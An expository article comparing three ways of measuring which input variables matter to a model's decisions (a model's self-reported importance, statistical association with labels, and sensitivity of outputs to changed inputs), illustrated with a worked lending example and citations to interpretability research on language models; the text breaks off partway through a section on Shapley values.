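# Which input variables matter to a model's decisions: self-reported importance, association with labels and behavioural sensitivity compared

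## Three ways to say that an input variable matters

Feature importance is the degree to which an input variable matters to a model that makes predictions or decisions. The models considered here work from a list of named variables. For example, a bank's model may use an applicant's income, debts and employment history to decide on a loan, and a hospital's may use a patient's age and tumour size to estimate the risk that a cancer comes back. People who build such models, regulate them or are affected by their decisions want to know which variables mattered. Statisticians usually look for the answer in the data or test the model from outside. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a user can also ask the model what mattered and get a fluent reply.

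"Importance" has several meanings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists some of them: a variable may be associated with an outcome, improve a prediction, change what a fitted model returns, or cause the outcome. These meanings coincide in simple settings but differ once variables overlap or stand in for one another. The paper treats them as separate scientific questions, with no single true importance underlying them.

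### Features, labels and outputs

A feature is a named input variable, such as income, with a value for each case. In a table, each row is a case and each column is a feature. The label is the correct or recorded outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The output is what the model returns. A good model's outputs mostly match the labels, so the two are easy to confuse, but a feature can be closely associated with one and not the other.

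*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical table of this kind, with about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender, and 21 features that include annual income, home ownership and loan purpose. Each loan is labelled "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off", the lender's term for a defaulted loan. The model outputs an estimated probability that the borrower repays in full.

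Some decisions have no label. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight language models match each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, to one of 13 financial advisers. The study does not score any recommendation as right or wrong. A researcher can still change a client's age and see whether the recommendation changes, but cannot work out how age relates to the correct adviser.

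Importance also depends on how many decisions are being explained. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook, separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. A past bankruptcy may lead to one applicant's refusal but, because bankruptcies are rare among applicants, barely affect an average over thousands. Income may have the largest average effect and still have played no part in a particular refusal. If changing a feature alone never changes the output, that feature doesn't matter in any individual case, but a feature that makes no difference near one applicant's values can still make a large difference near another's.

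### From a table row to a prompt

A language model takes text, so someone has to write each table row out in words, a step called serialization. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) did this for a table of personal incomes. One row became "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594.", followed by the question "Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars? Yes or no?" They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" and took the more likely word as the decision. They tried nine ways of writing a row, including plain lists and sentences written by another language model.

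Later work has mostly kept to lists. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) writes a row as "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4", and Pawar and colleagues put each client field on its own line. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) puts many rows into one prompt and codes the values as integers. A breast cancer patient's row begins "age=2, menopause=2, tumor-size=0" and ends with "class=?", and a glossary explains that a tumour size of 0 means 0 to 4 millimetres. The model must return one integer per row.

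Writing the row out makes the feature's name part of the input. A conventional program such as LightGBM, which builds decision trees from labelled cases, would learn the same trees if the income column were headed "column 9". A language model can make decisions without labelled cases (zero-shot), and Hegselmann and colleagues attribute much of that ability to the information in column names and values. A language model can similarly use the column name to give an opinion on the importance of income before it receives any loan data.

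### Three measures and the people who need them

Self-reported importance is the ranking or score that a model gives its input variables when asked which ones matter. Label association is how strongly a variable is statistically related to the label in the data, regardless of what the model does. It is often measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the variable reduces uncertainty about the label. Behavioural sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when someone changes, removes or masks the variable.

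In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, a feature has zero marginal association with the label when the two are statistically independent, and zero functional importance when the model's output can be written as a function of the other features alone. The first depends only on the data and the second only on the model. Neither definition involves the model's self-report, which is a further output that can be right or wrong about either.

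Different people need different measures. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a loan applicant whom a bank has refused and who wants to know what would have to change for the bank's model to approve the loan. Changing a feature that the model ignores won't help, even if that feature predicts repayment well, so the applicant needs a measure of behavioural sensitivity. A biologist searching for the genes that govern a tumour's response to a drug has little interest in any particular model, so label association is much closer to what the biologist needs. If two genes are correlated and both carry information about the response, both deserve a laboratory test, even if the model used only one.

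Chen and colleagues tested both cases with two versions of the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features could be revealed. The first version credits only features that the model uses, while the second also spreads credit to features correlated with them. On LendingClub loans, they reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order each version ranked them. Following the first version's order lowered the predicted odds of default far more. For the biological case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version recovered more of the 40. Both versions explain a model's output, so neither is strictly a label association, but the experiment shows that a ranking that serves one of these people well can serve the other badly.

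Self-reports appeal mostly to people who run systems built on language models. Pawar and colleagues describe operators who read the factors a model names in order to diagnose errors, revise prompts or decide when a case should go to a human. Getting a self-report takes one question and requires neither labels nor repeated runs. The report is useful for these purposes only if it agrees with the model's behaviour.

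Researchers also ask the question in different ways. Pawar's team asked for the three features that most influenced one decision. Li and colleagues showed a whole table and asked for all features in order of importance "for predicting the target variable", which a model could answer by describing the data rather than its own decisions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) named one feature, without showing a case, and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. A model's answer about a task in general may be accurate even if it differs from what influenced one decision.

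### A lender's model

The following invented example is small enough to compute every measure by hand. A lender's model receives three features for each applicant: income (high or low), home ownership (yes or no) and loan purpose (say, a car or a holiday). The label is whether the applicant repays.

Half the applicants have a high income. Of these, 90% own a home, compared with 10% of low-income applicants. Repayment depends only on income, and 80% of high-income applicants repay, compared with 20% of low-income applicants. Purpose is unrelated to the other three variables.

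The model approves exactly those who own homes. If the entry for home ownership is missing, it falls back on income and approves those whose income is high. It never uses purpose. For 1,000 applicants with complete forms, the numbers are these:

| Income | Owns a home | Applicants | Of whom repay | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 450 | 360 | Approve |
| High | No | 50 | 40 | Refuse |
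| Low | Yes | 50 | 10 | Approve |
| Low | No | 450 | 90 | Refuse |

Asked which features matter to its decisions, the model answers: income, then home ownership, then purpose.

Home ownership in this example is interpretable because it has a clear meaning to people, but it is not causal because changing it in the world need not change whether an applicant repays. A low-income renter who was given a house would still have a 20% chance of repaying. Home ownership is a proxy, a feature that predicts the label because it is associated with something else, in this case income. It does cause the model's decision, though, since changing that one entry on the form turns a refusal into an approval.

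### Comparing two rankings

Each measure puts the features in an order, so to compare measures one compares orders. The usual tool is Spearman rank correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that a high place in one ranking says little about the place in the other. For m features, take the difference d between each feature's two ranks, square the differences, add them up, and compute

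ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1)).

Suppose a doctor ranks four features of a breast cancer in the order tumour size, lymph nodes, grade, age, and a model ranks them lymph nodes, tumour size, grade, age. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the model had reversed the doctor's list, the squares would add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and ρ would be 1 − 120/60 = −1. The formula holds only without ties. Tied features share the average of their ranks, and when there are ties, ρ is calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

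A high ρ between short rankings can easily arise by chance. Three features have only six possible orders, so without ties ρ can take four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a random order matches perfectly one time in six. Pawar and colleagues correlate exactly three named features per response, so only their averages over many responses deserve attention. Four features are little better. On Iris, a classic dataset of flowers with four measurements each, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between what Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reported and how its accuracy changed when they deleted features. The p-value was 0.20, so unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five.

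Spearman correlation also ignores how much more one feature matters than another. A feature counts as one place ahead of the next whether it settles nearly every decision or matters only slightly more. The correlation covers only the features on the list, and a model can rank the three features it names perfectly but omit a fourth that mattered more, so Pawar's team test for omissions separately.

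### Faithfulness

A self-report is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the model's decisions. The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

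Two of their guidelines apply to the measures above. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell how the model had reasoned would not need the explanation. The second is that the test should not use the correct answers, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. So a match between a self-report and the label associations is not evidence that the self-report is faithful, since it may simply describe what a sensible model would do.

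Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. There is less agreement on how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. Many of these tests compare a model's explanation with its outputs on altered inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that tests of outputs alone establish whether a model is consistent with itself, not what happens inside it. This objection is sound for claims about internal reasoning. It applies less to a claim such as "income mattered most to the decision", which implies something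 about how decisions respond to income and is wrong if they don't respond that way.

In the lender example, the rule is known, so the model's answer can be checked against it. The model correctly ranks purpose last. Ranking income first is plausible, since most loan officers would do the same, but it is unfaithful for all 1,000 applicants in the table because income never affects the decision on a complete form. It would be accurate only for an applicant who left the home ownership question blank.

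## Association with the label

Measuring label association requires only a table of past cases with their recorded outcomes. It does not require running the model under study, so the measure is easy to calculate, and a lender can do so before choosing a model. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what any particular model does.

### Mutual information

Mutual information starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, which statisticians usually count in bits. For a label Y whose values y occur with probabilities p(y), the entropy is

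H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A label that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss, and a label that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns the value of the feature X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the lender example, half of the applicants repay, so repayment has an entropy of 1 bit. Among high-income applicants 80% repay, and among low-income applicants 20% do. Both splits have an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the mutual information between income and repayment is 0.278 bits. Of the 500 homeowners 370 repay, and of the 500 other applicants 130 do. These 74/26 splits have an entropy of 0.827 bits, so the mutual information for home ownership is 0.173 bits. For purpose it is zero. Income has a low value for such a useful feature because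 a lender who knows that someone has an 80% chance of repaying is still quite unsure whether they will.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides by an entropy to give a scale from 0 to 1. There are several versions. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the label's uncertainty that the feature removes. Another common version divides by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2 × I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

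Income, home ownership and repayment each have an entropy of 1 bit, so both versions give 0.278 and 0.173 here. On other tables, the two versions can rank features differently, because the second lowers the scores of features with many values.

Features with many distinct values are marked down because mutual information can overstate how well they predict. Suppose the lender's table also has an account number, different for each of the 1,000 applicants. Within the table, the number determines who repaid, so it scores the full 1 bit, although it is useless for predicting whether the next applicant will repay. Dividing by the average entropy of the account number and the repayment label cuts this to 0.18, which is still higher than the score for home ownership. Normalising only reduces the problem, so a feature with many rare values still needs to be grouped into broader categories or checked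 on new cases.

### Cramér's V and correlation coefficients

Li and colleagues use NMI as their main measure of label association. They add Cramér's V for categorical labels and a correlation coefficient for numerical ones.

Cramér's V compares the counts in a cross-table with the counts that independence would produce. For each cell, take the squared difference between the actual and expected counts and divide it by the expected count. The sum over all cells is χ² (chi-squared), and

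V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))),

where n is the number of cases and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. If income and repayment were independent, each of the four cells would hold 250 applicants. The actual counts are 400, 100, 100 and 400, so χ² is 360 and V is 0.6. For home ownership V is 0.48. The order is the same as with mutual information, although the numbers are not comparable.

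Pearson's correlation measures how closely two numerical variables follow a straight line. Like Spearman's, it has a sign. Mutual information has no sign, so the figure for income would be 0.278 bits whether richer people repaid more often or less often. However, a correlation can miss a relationship that changes direction. Raskutti and colleagues give the textbook example of a label equal to the square of a normally distributed feature with mean zero. The feature determines the label completely, so their mutual information is positive, but their correlation is zero. The same could happen with age and a disease that mostly affects the very young and the very old.

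### Alone, or in addition to the other features

All of these figures describe marginal association, which considers one feature by itself. Conditional association is what a feature adds for someone who already has the others. Writing Z for all the other features, the conditional mutual information is

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X, Z).

Home ownership adds no information about repayment once income is known. Among high-income applicants, 360 of 450 owners and 40 of 50 non-owners repay, which is 80% in both cases. Among low-income applicants, both rates are 20%. Income adds 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits once home ownership is known, well below its marginal 0.278 bits, because home ownership already provides part of the same information.

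A feature with zero conditional association can therefore be replaced by the other features, but it may still be informative on its own. If the form included both annual and monthly income, each would have 0.278 bits alone and zero given the other. Dropping every feature with zero conditional association would remove both, losing the best predictor in the table.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of the others and adds no information about the label beyond what they provide, it also has no association with the label by itself. So home ownership can have a marginal association and no conditional one only because it overlaps with income. A feature that looks useless alone can add a great deal to the others even without any overlap.

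### The MONK-1 puzzle

MONK-1 is one of three artificial puzzles from 1991, designed to compare learning algorithms. Each case has six attributes. Attributes a1, a2 and a4 each take three values, a5 takes four, and a3 and a6 each take two, which makes 432 combinations. The label is true when a1 equals a2 or a5 equals 1.

The label is true for exactly half of the 432 combinations, so its entropy is 1 bit. Whatever the value of a1, a2 matches it in a third of cases, and a5 equals 1 in a quarter of the rest. The chance of a true label is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 for every value of a1, so the mutual information between a1 and the label is zero. The same holds for a2. The label is always true when a5 equals 1. In the other three-quarters of cases it is true a third of the time, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between a5 and the label is therefore 1 − 0.75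 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits.

| Attribute | Alone (bits) | Given all the others (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0.689 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.689 |
| a5 | 0.311 | 0.541 |
| a3, a4, a6 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional figures reverse the order. The label is still quite uncertain when only a1 is unknown, more so than when only a5 is unknown. A marginal ranking puts a1 and a2 level with three attributes that the rule does not use. Li and colleagues list a5, a2 and a1 as the top three attributes for MONK-1 by NMI, but on the full set of combinations only a5's first place reflects the rule, and the other two places must come from tie-breaking or chance.

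### Importance from a separately trained model

Counting is enough to measure conditional association when there are three yes-or-no features. With 20 features, almost every combination of values occurs once or never, which leaves too few cases to compare. The usual solution is to train a separate model to predict the labels and test which features its accuracy depends on.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the quantity that such an exercise should estimate. Take the best possible predictor that uses all the features and the best possible predictor that uses all but one. The importance of the missing feature is the difference in how well they predict. In practice, a researcher trains one flexible model with the feature and another without it, then compares them on cases that neither has seen.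 The researcher can choose the yardstick. If it is the share of the label's entropy that the predictor removes, the importance equals the conditional mutual information divided by H(Y). If it is accuracy, the lender's table gives the following, against a best possible accuracy of 80% with all three features:

| Feature | Alone (bits) | Given the other two (bits) | Best accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
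| Income | 0.278 | 0.105 | 74% |
| Home ownership | 0.173 | 0 | 80% |
| Purpose | 0 | 0 | 80% |

This approach detects interactions such as the one in MONK-1 and accepts numerical features without grouping them. Williamson and colleagues' version also provides confidence intervals. The approach assumes that the models are flexible enough to come close to the best predictor. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the label is the square of one feature, and the table also has a column containing that square. The extra column adds no information, but a model that can only fit straight lines fails without it, so the column looks important. Accuracy can also miss informative features. If a feature moves an applicant's chance of repaying from 80% to 90%, the best guess is still that the applicant will repay, so accuracy stays the same.

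Overlapping features make importance hard to estimate from finite data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds an artificial feature to a real dataset. The feature has a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the original features and contains no new information about the label. Retraining without it should give an importance of zero, but the estimates varied widely and were often non-zero. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, had a related difficulty when they used about 800 features of 611 HIV viruses to predict whether an antibody would neutralise each virus. The confidence intervals for single features often included zero, but clear differences appeared when they removed whole groups of related features. In the lender's table, removing income and home ownership together lowers the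 best accuracy from 80% to 50%. Removing only one of them does not cause this drop.

A common shortcut is to train one model on all the features and read the importances from it, but the result depends on which features that model came to use during training. Raskutti and colleagues describe a table with two identical columns, either of which predicts the label perfectly. A collection of randomised decision trees will split sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, so both receive some importance, although either could be removed without losing accuracy. These importances measure how the separate model behaves, so they reflect association with the label only to the extent that the model has learned the data well.

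### What association cannot show about a model

Mutual information, conditional mutual information and the importances of a separately trained model are all computed from the feature columns and the label column. Two models that follow different rules can receive the same table, and these measures will then be the same for both, so they cannot be used to determine which rule either model follows.

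Three hypothetical lenders assess the same 1,000 applicants. One approves homeowners, one approves people with high incomes, and one approves everybody who wants a car. Income's association with the label is 0.278 bits for all three. That figure measures what a good decision-maker could gain from knowing income, but the third lender gains nothing from it. Williamson and colleagues also separate a feature's predictive value from an algorithm's use of it, but they want to measure the predictive value. They warn that a valuable feature can look unimportant merely because a given algorithm hardly uses it.

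Feature importances from a separately trained model can also be a poor guide to which features the model under study uses. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues computed Shapley values for language models and for LightGBM on the same financial tables. The two sets correlated weakly. They agreed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down only 50–60% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance.

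The first step needs a qualification, because a model's past decisions can determine which cases have labels. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the lender in the example kept records only of approved loans, every borrower in the table would own a home. Income's association with repayment would still be 0.105 bits. Home ownership would have no association because it would never vary, so the only feature the model used would look irrelevant.

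### When the model is accurate

One reasonable reply to this argument is that if a model is known to be accurate, a feature's association with the label should be at least some evidence that the model uses it. An accurate model must get its information from somewhere, and the features most closely associated with the label are the most likely source.

Zhao and Williamson make this reply precise by comparing a feature's importance to a fitted model with its importance to the best possible predictor. They measure both by the rise in mean squared error when the feature is unavailable. The difference between the two depends only on how far the model falls short of the best predictor, with the feature and without it, and it shrinks to zero if both shortfalls do. In their simulation, two of 60 features predicted the outcome, each with a true importance of 0.0710. The importance was 0.0708 for a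 logistic regression, which had the right form for the data, and 0.0571 for a linear model, which did not.

The condition is that the model be close to the best possible predictor, which a respectable accuracy doesn't guarantee. The lender's model approves 370 people who repay and refuses 370 who would not have, so it is right 74% of the time. A manager who saw that accuracy next to the associations would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model relies mainly on income.

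A model that used only purpose would be right half the time, so this more accurate model must use something else. A model must be using a feature if it is more accurate than any rule could be without that feature. Without income, the best achievable accuracy is 74%, so a model that was right 78% of the time would have to use income, but one at 74% might or might not. The best accuracy without a feature reflects the feature's conditional association with the label, so a high marginal association doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

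The same check works on MONK-1, where a rule that uses only a5 is right 75% of the time. The best accuracy Li and colleagues report on it is 75.9%, from Qwen3-8B, a small open model given labelled examples. They tested it on a fifth of the rows, about 87 cases, so the difference from 75% is less than one case. That accuracy is no evidence that the model used a1 and a2.

The check cannot prove that a model uses home ownership, because the best possible accuracy is 80% with or without it. The lender's model uses only home ownership, but finding this out requires changing that entry on the form and seeing whether the decision changes.

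## Sensitivity of decisions to changes in the input

To measure behavioural sensitivity, a researcher alters the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. This requires being able to run the model but not seeing its internal workings, and some versions need no labels. The ranking of the input variables can reverse depending on what is altered (one value, all the values but one, or a whole column) and what is measured (changed decisions, loss of accuracy or a shift in probability).

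The lender's model approves homeowners and falls back on income when the entry for home ownership is missing. Some methods remove both entries, so the example needs one more rule: with neither entry, the model refuses. For the 1,000 applicants, the methods then give these results:

| Test | Income | Home ownership | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the value: share of decisions that change (necessity score) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
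| Mask everything else: share of decisions that stay the same (sufficiency score) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle the column: accuracy lost | 0 | 24 points | 0 |
| Delete the column: accuracy lost (LAO score) | 0 | −6 points | 0 |
| Average size of the Shapley value, with removed entries left blank | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Weight in a regression on the model's decisions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Home ownership is the most important variable in every row but one, where it is the least important. Income ranges from unimportant to nearly as important as home ownership.

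### Changing one value

The necessity score is how often changing one feature alone changes the decision. Pawar and colleagues write M(x) for the model's decision on case x, and x₋f for the same case with feature f changed. The score is

PN(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ M(x)],

where the term in brackets counts 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of valid responses. They submitted each altered client profile three times, so with three valid responses a feature can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for a given client.

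In the lender example, switching the home ownership entry reverses every decision, so its necessity score is 1. Changing income or purpose on a complete form never affects the decision, so both score 0.

The necessity score depends on the replacement value. Pawar and colleagues used the most different valid value they could construct. They flipped yes-or-no answers, replaced a rating of x on a 1–10 scale with 11 − x, and replaced a text entry with the option that shared the fewest words with it. This rule changes some clients' values much more than others', since a rating of 1 becomes 10 but a rating of 5 becomes only 6. A low necessity score may therefore mean that the model ignores the feature, or that the test barely changed it.

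A value can also be replaced with a blank. If the researcher erases the home ownership entry, the lender's model uses income instead, which leads to the same decision for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so the necessity score falls from 1 to 0.1. Both scores are correct, but the first is useful to an applicant who wonders whether owning a home would have changed the decision, and the second to a manager who wonders what happens when applicants skip the question. Pawar and colleagues preferred valid values for the client profiles because a blank may itself influence a recommendation, and they found that the choice affects the scores.

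Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed decision may be due to chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares distributions of answers. The method collects several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then tests whether answers differ more between the two groups than within the original group. It replaces single words with near-synonyms, but the same check works for a field in a table. If the model chooses a different adviser in one run out of ten when the profile is unchanged, a necessity score of 0.1 is no evidence that a feature matters.

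Counting changed decisions also ignores the size of each change. In a second task, Pawar's team had models rate the risk of user prompts from 1 to 5, and a one-point change counted as much as a four-point change. A large change in a model's estimate may not alter the decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 60%, and removing an applicant's employment history lowers the estimate from 95% to 65%. The applicant is still approved, so the employment history has a necessity score of 0 for this applicant.

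Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) use cases like this in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* to argue that importance scores for predictions explain decisions poorly, because a feature can have a large score without affecting the decision. Their argument holds for an applicant who wants to know why a bank turned them down. But a bank that also uses the estimate to set the interest rate would have reason to care about the drop from 95% to 65%.

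### Keeping one value and masking the rest

The sufficiency score reverses the test. Writing x₊f for a case in which only feature f keeps its value, it is

PS(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[M(x₊f) = M(x)].

Pawar and colleagues kept one client field and replaced the other 17 with a marker for unknown information. They left the list of 13 advisers in place because the model had to choose from it. A high score means the model often picked the same adviser from that field alone.

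For the lender, home ownership alone reproduces every decision, so its sufficiency score is 1. Income alone has a sufficiency score of 0.9, because the model uses it when home ownership is missing, and for 900 applicants it leads to the same decision as home ownership. Income's necessity score is 0, because it has no effect on the decision when the form is complete.

Purpose has a sufficiency score of 0.5 although the model never uses it, because the model refuses everyone when the other two entries are masked, and it had already refused half the applicants. A sufficiency score therefore needs to be compared with the score for a fully masked form, which is also 0.5 here. The same could happen with advisers if a model given almost no information about a client always chose the same generalist.

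Necessity and sufficiency scores often give different rankings on real tasks too. Pawar's team ranked the three features that a model had named, once by necessity and once by sufficiency. For adviser recommendations, the average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model. With averages this low, a claim about what "most influenced" a decision could be right by one score and wrong by the other.

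### Shuffling a column

Shuffling keeps every value in a column but deals the values out again at random among the cases. The importance of the feature is the resulting rise in error:

importance = (average loss after shuffling) − (average loss before),

where the loss is a penalty for each mistake, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of randomised decision trees. It works with any model, and it needs labels because it measures mistakes.

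Shuffling the home ownership column gives each applicant an even chance of receiving a "yes", whatever their income. The lender's decisions become unrelated to repayment, and accuracy falls on average from 74% to 50%, a loss of 24 points. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) prefer a ratio, which they call model reliance. Here the error rate rises from 26% to 50%, so the ratio is 1.92, where 1 would mean no reliance. Shuffling changes only about half the decisions, because half the applicants receive the home ownership answer they already had, whereas flipping each answer changes every decision.

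Shuffling also creates unusual cases. The table has 50 low-income homeowners before shuffling and about 250 after. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example, where shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex produces pregnant men. A model trained on real patients had no such cases in its training data, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary.

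Hooker and Mentch tested shuffling on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. When all ten features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When two of the five features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling ranked the pair above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Shuffling still gave the right order for a linear model, because a linear model applies the same straight-line rule to cases unlike any in its training data.

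The lender's model also has a definite rule for every combination of values, so the 24-point loss accurately describes it. For a model with no such rule, shuffling may still correctly show how it behaves on strange cases, but that is a poor guide to how it will behave on the cases it is used for.

One remedy is conditional shuffling, which exchanges values only between similar cases. If the researcher shuffles home ownership separately among high-income and low-income applicants, the table keeps a realistic mix of income and home ownership. About 180 of the 1,000 decisions change, but the expected accuracy stays at 74% because owners and non-owners within each income group repay at the same rate. Measured by the loss of accuracy, home ownership now has an importance of zero, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

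*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that conditional shuffling can substantially understate importance when features are highly correlated, and that it estimates the same quantity as dropping the feature and training a new model. That quantity is the feature's conditional association with the label, so conditional shuffling measures a property of the data even though it appears to test the model.

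The change in accuracy cannot be read from the 180 changed decisions alone, because a change can correct a mistake or introduce one, and the two can cancel. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier work by Datta and others that measures how much predictions change, whether or not accuracy does. Counting changed outputs is the better test of whether a model uses a feature, since lost accuracy measures whether using the feature improves the model's decisions.

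### Deleting a column

The leave-any-out (LAO) score is the fall in performance when a feature is missing from every case:

Δⱼ = Perf(D) − Perf(D without column j),

where Perf is accuracy or another performance measure and D is the table. Li and colleagues physically remove the feature's name and value from every row and send the shortened table to the model again. They read a larger Δ as stronger reliance.

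Deleting home ownership raises the lender's accuracy from 74% to 80%, so the feature's LAO score is −6 points. The model now decides by income, which changes 100 decisions. It approves the 50 high-income applicants without homes, 40 of whom repay, and refuses the 50 low-income homeowners, 40 of whom would not have repaid. In each group, correct decisions rise from 10 to 40. Deleting either income or purpose changes nothing, so both score 0. LAO therefore ranks income and purpose joint first and home ownership last, although home ownership determines every decision on the full input.

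Li and colleagues' charts use one colour for features whose removal slightly improved performance or barely changed it. Grouping them this way is misleading for the lender, where the negative score comes from heavy reliance on an inferior feature. Ranking features by the size of Δ, ignoring its sign, would put home ownership first but would still miss features whose removal caused gains and losses that cancelled out. Reporting the number of changed decisions next to each LAO score would solve both problems.

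More fundamentally, deleting a feature can switch the model to another rule. Fisher and colleagues object to retraining without a feature on similar grounds, because the result depends on two models and does not measure how much either relies on the feature. A language model can take a shorter list of features without retraining, but if it handles that list differently, as the lender's model does, the comparison is still between two decision rules. When the prompt includes labelled examples, deletion removes the feature from those too, and the model may infer a new rule from what is left.

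LAO scores from small tables are also imprecise. A test set made up of a fifth of the 277 patients in Li and colleagues' breast cancer data has about 55 patients, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. If several features have scores within a few points of zero, their order may be mostly due to chance.

LAO is still the right measure for deciding whether to collect a piece of information. The lender's manager could stop asking about home ownership and make better decisions with a shorter form. The manager would not have learned this from the necessity score or the 24 points lost by shuffling.

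### Features that back each other up

Income has necessity and LAO scores of 0, but if the manager removes both income and home ownership, the model refuses everyone and accuracy falls to 50%. The model can use either feature in place of the other, so removing one at a time doesn't show what they contribute together. Li and colleagues account for this by letting their method delete a predefined group of columns.

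A test that replaces one feature's value can also miss that feature's influence when another feature can produce the same decision. Suppose a model approves anyone with a high salary or large savings. For an applicant with both, lowering either one does not change the approval, so each has a necessity score of 0. Each has a sufficiency score of 1 because either one is enough for approval.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues address this by explaining a decision with a set of features. Changing all the features in the set must change the decision, while changing only some of them must not. In the lender example, if "changing" means erasing the entry, there are these results:

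- For the 450 high-income homeowners, erasing either entry leaves the approval in place and erasing both leads to a refusal. The explanation is income and home ownership together.
- For the 50 low-income homeowners, erasing home ownership is enough to lose the approval.
- For the 50 high-income applicants without homes, erasing home ownership is enough to gain one.
- For the 450 low-income applicants without homes, no erasure changes the refusal, because the model also refuses when it has no information.

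As the last group shows, explanations of this kind mainly suit decisions that depart from a default. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this limitation because a system usually makes its default decision when it lacks evidence for another. A refused applicant may still want a reason, and to find one, the test would have to replace entries with better values.

The main difficulty in searching for sets of features is the number of combinations. Pawar's client profiles have 18 features, which form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search procedure that avoids trying every set. However, a decision can have several valid explanations, and someone then has to choose which to report.

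### Shapley values

When features are removed one after another, the measured effect of each also depends on the order. Suppose a model approves a homeowner with a high income, and either feature is enough for approval. Erasing income first changes nothing, and erasing home ownership then loses the approval, so the whole effect is attributed to home ownership. In the opposite order, it is attributed to income. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each feature's effect over all the orders.

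Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the extra profit when that person joins the others, which varies with who is already there. For features, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let m be the total number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

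φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

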